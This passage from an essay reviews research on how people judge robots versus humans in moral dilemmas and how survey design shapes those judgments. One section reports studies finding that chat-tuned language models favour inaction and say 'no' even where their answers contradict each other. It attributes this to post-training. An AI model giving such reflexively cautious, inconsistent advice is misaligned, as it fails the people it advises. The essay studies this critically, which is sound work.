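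Public judgments may be most useful for predicting a backlash, since they can do that whether or not they are fair. A railway company that knows people will be angry with a robot that stood by can prepare for the anger. But ratings of imaginary events may predict real reactions poorly. In Hu and colleagues' discrimination stories, the gaps between human and AI were larger for emotion and willingness to act than for moral judgment, so a company that asked only about moral judgment would have missed them. It would do better to measure the reactions it wants to predict, such as complaints or cancelled contracts.

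The main objection to following public opinion is that a common judgment can be mistaken. Chen and Xie accept that data from thought experiments can't establish moral truths. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for alignment. These arguments challenge the reliability of people's values by pointing to how those values evolved. For example, someone might argue that people hesitate to sacrifice the single miner because evolution gave them an aversion to violence, not because the sacrifice is wrong.

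One reply is that evolution presumably also shaped people's concern for the other four miners. If its influence discredits one intuition, it may discredit both, leaving a designer with no intuition to align the robot with. The argument works only if there is some way to tell which intuitions evolution has distorted.

A more useful test is whether a judgment changes for no good reason. The blame asymmetry may depend on whether the wording draws attention to the victim, even though the same man dies either way. If larger studies confirm this, designers should give the asymmetry little moral weight, though it could still help them predict complaints. The drop in approval when a scenario mentions the engineers is harder to dismiss, because people may then be judging a different act.

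People may judge machines and humans differently for reasons other than prejudice. Chu and colleagues suggest that people who judge driverless cars more harshly may be reasonably sceptical of an unfamiliar technology, may hold it to an appropriately higher standard because it lacks human limitations, or may be putting useful pressure on its makers to improve it. Researchers can't distinguish these attitudes from prejudice using the ratings alone.

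### From imaginary robots to language models

Nearly all the experiments describe machines that participants have never encountered, such as a repair robot that decides by itself whom to save. But people use language models every day and ask them for moral advice. A chatbot usually advises somebody who then decides, rather than acting once in an emergency as the robot does. It can also decline to answer, a kind of inaction that the mine story doesn't include. And because one model gives similar advice to many people, its answers are more like a standing policy than like the repairman's choice, which is another reason to ask what designers should do.

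Language models also behave differently from the utilitarian machine that people imagine. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans, using a test that included 13 dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this happened whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so strictness about rules alone doesn't explain it.

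Most models also leaned towards the answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model says no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Those answers contradict each other under any moral theory. A preference for inaction, by contrast, isn't obviously a mistake, since many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it.

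Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies again in a second set of dilemmas and in everyday conflicts from Reddit. The likely cause is the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 without this training showed neither bias, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. In Dolan's article, Maier blames efforts to match what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

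This is a problem for anyone who wants to align AI by asking people what they approve of, because people may approve of each cautious answer on its own when few of them would defend the overall pattern. Cheung and colleagues write, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". But the evidence about the cause comes from versions of a single model, so other companies' training may work differently.

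*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. If a model advises the driver not to intervene in either version, the deer is left to suffer in the first and is killed in the second.

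On average, eight models chose inaction in both versions of 30% of the scenario pairs, with individual models ranging from 6% to 55%. Five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%. In each of three model families, the larger model did this less often than the smaller one. But Lee and colleagues selected scenarios that tend to bring out the bias, and the eight models averaged 17% in a random sample from their wider collection. Also, "no" always means inaction in their pairs, so a habit of saying no would produce the same result as a preference for inaction.

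Instructing the eight models to reason step by step reduced the average from 30% to 14%. But the share of pairs in which they intervened both times rose from 6% to 14%, so part of the improvement was a bias towards intervening. Another reason for caution is that models' moral answers can shift when researchers merely relabel "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", as Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. The tendency towards inaction is fairly well supported for the models tested, but its size is uncertain, and those models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

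If people do blame machines more for failing to act, these models lean towards the choice that people will blame them for. That would strengthen the argument about explanations, but it is a guess, because people in the mine experiments judged a robot that let four miners die, not a chatbot that gave cautious advice. Maier says it is also an open question how much such advice sways people.

Researchers also can't fill the gap by asking language models to stand in for the public. Chu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same crash story that the Chinese participants had read. It rated the machine and its manufacturer 0.71 points more blameworthy than the human driver, compared with 0.50 for the participants. GPT-4's answers also varied less, which made the standardized difference (*d*) 0.99, compared with 0.27 for people. The older GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. A survey of simulated respondents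 could therefore exaggerate a real difference or miss it, depending on the model.

### What each claim can support

Anyone who surveys people about values for AI can easily improve the survey by stating whether respondents are judging a human, an AI or a designer. Respondents asked "Should AI sacrifice one person to save several?" have to guess whether the question is about the machine or the people who build it.

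The order of the questions may matter as well. At the end of their survey, Chen and Xie asked everyone to rate the importance of purity, a concern with sanctity and human dignity, for judging people and for judging AI. Participants who had just judged the repairman rated it 1.85 points higher for AI than for people, compared with 1.33 points higher among those who had just judged the robot (p = .002). This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests earlier questions can change what people say they value in AI. Survey designers should therefore randomize the order or ask each person about only one target.

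| Claim | Strength of the evidence | A use it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Most Americans want the agent in the mine story to save the four | Strong for this story, whether the agent is a human or a robot | A starting point for designing systems that face very similar emergencies |
| People want a machine to make the sacrifice more than they want a human to | Weak in the United States when the death is a side effect, moderate in Japan, mixed when the victim is a means | A hypothesis to test in each new domain, not a design rule |
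| Answers change when people judge the designers | Moderate, from one large preregistered experiment | Stating in every value survey whether a human, an AI or a designer is being judged |
| People blame a robot more than a human for standing by | Moderate for the mine story, but the pattern reverses in some others | Predicting complaints in similar cases |
| A machine's explanation reduces that blame | Weak, with no direct test | Testing explanations before release, but not justifying a legal duty to explain |
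| Blame for an AI reduces blame for its company | Weak, and some results point the other way | A warning to watch for scapegoating, but not the main case for a liability law |
| Mock jurors shift an AI's fault to victims or users | Suggestive, from one study | Testing jury instructions that name the developer and the company using the system |
| People distrust AI moral advisers, even after adjustment for agreement | Fairly strong for imaginary advisers | Predicting reluctance to use such systems |
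| Language models favour inaction more than people do | Fairly strong for the models tested in 2025, unknown for the newest | Checking a model's advice with reworded questions before relying on it |
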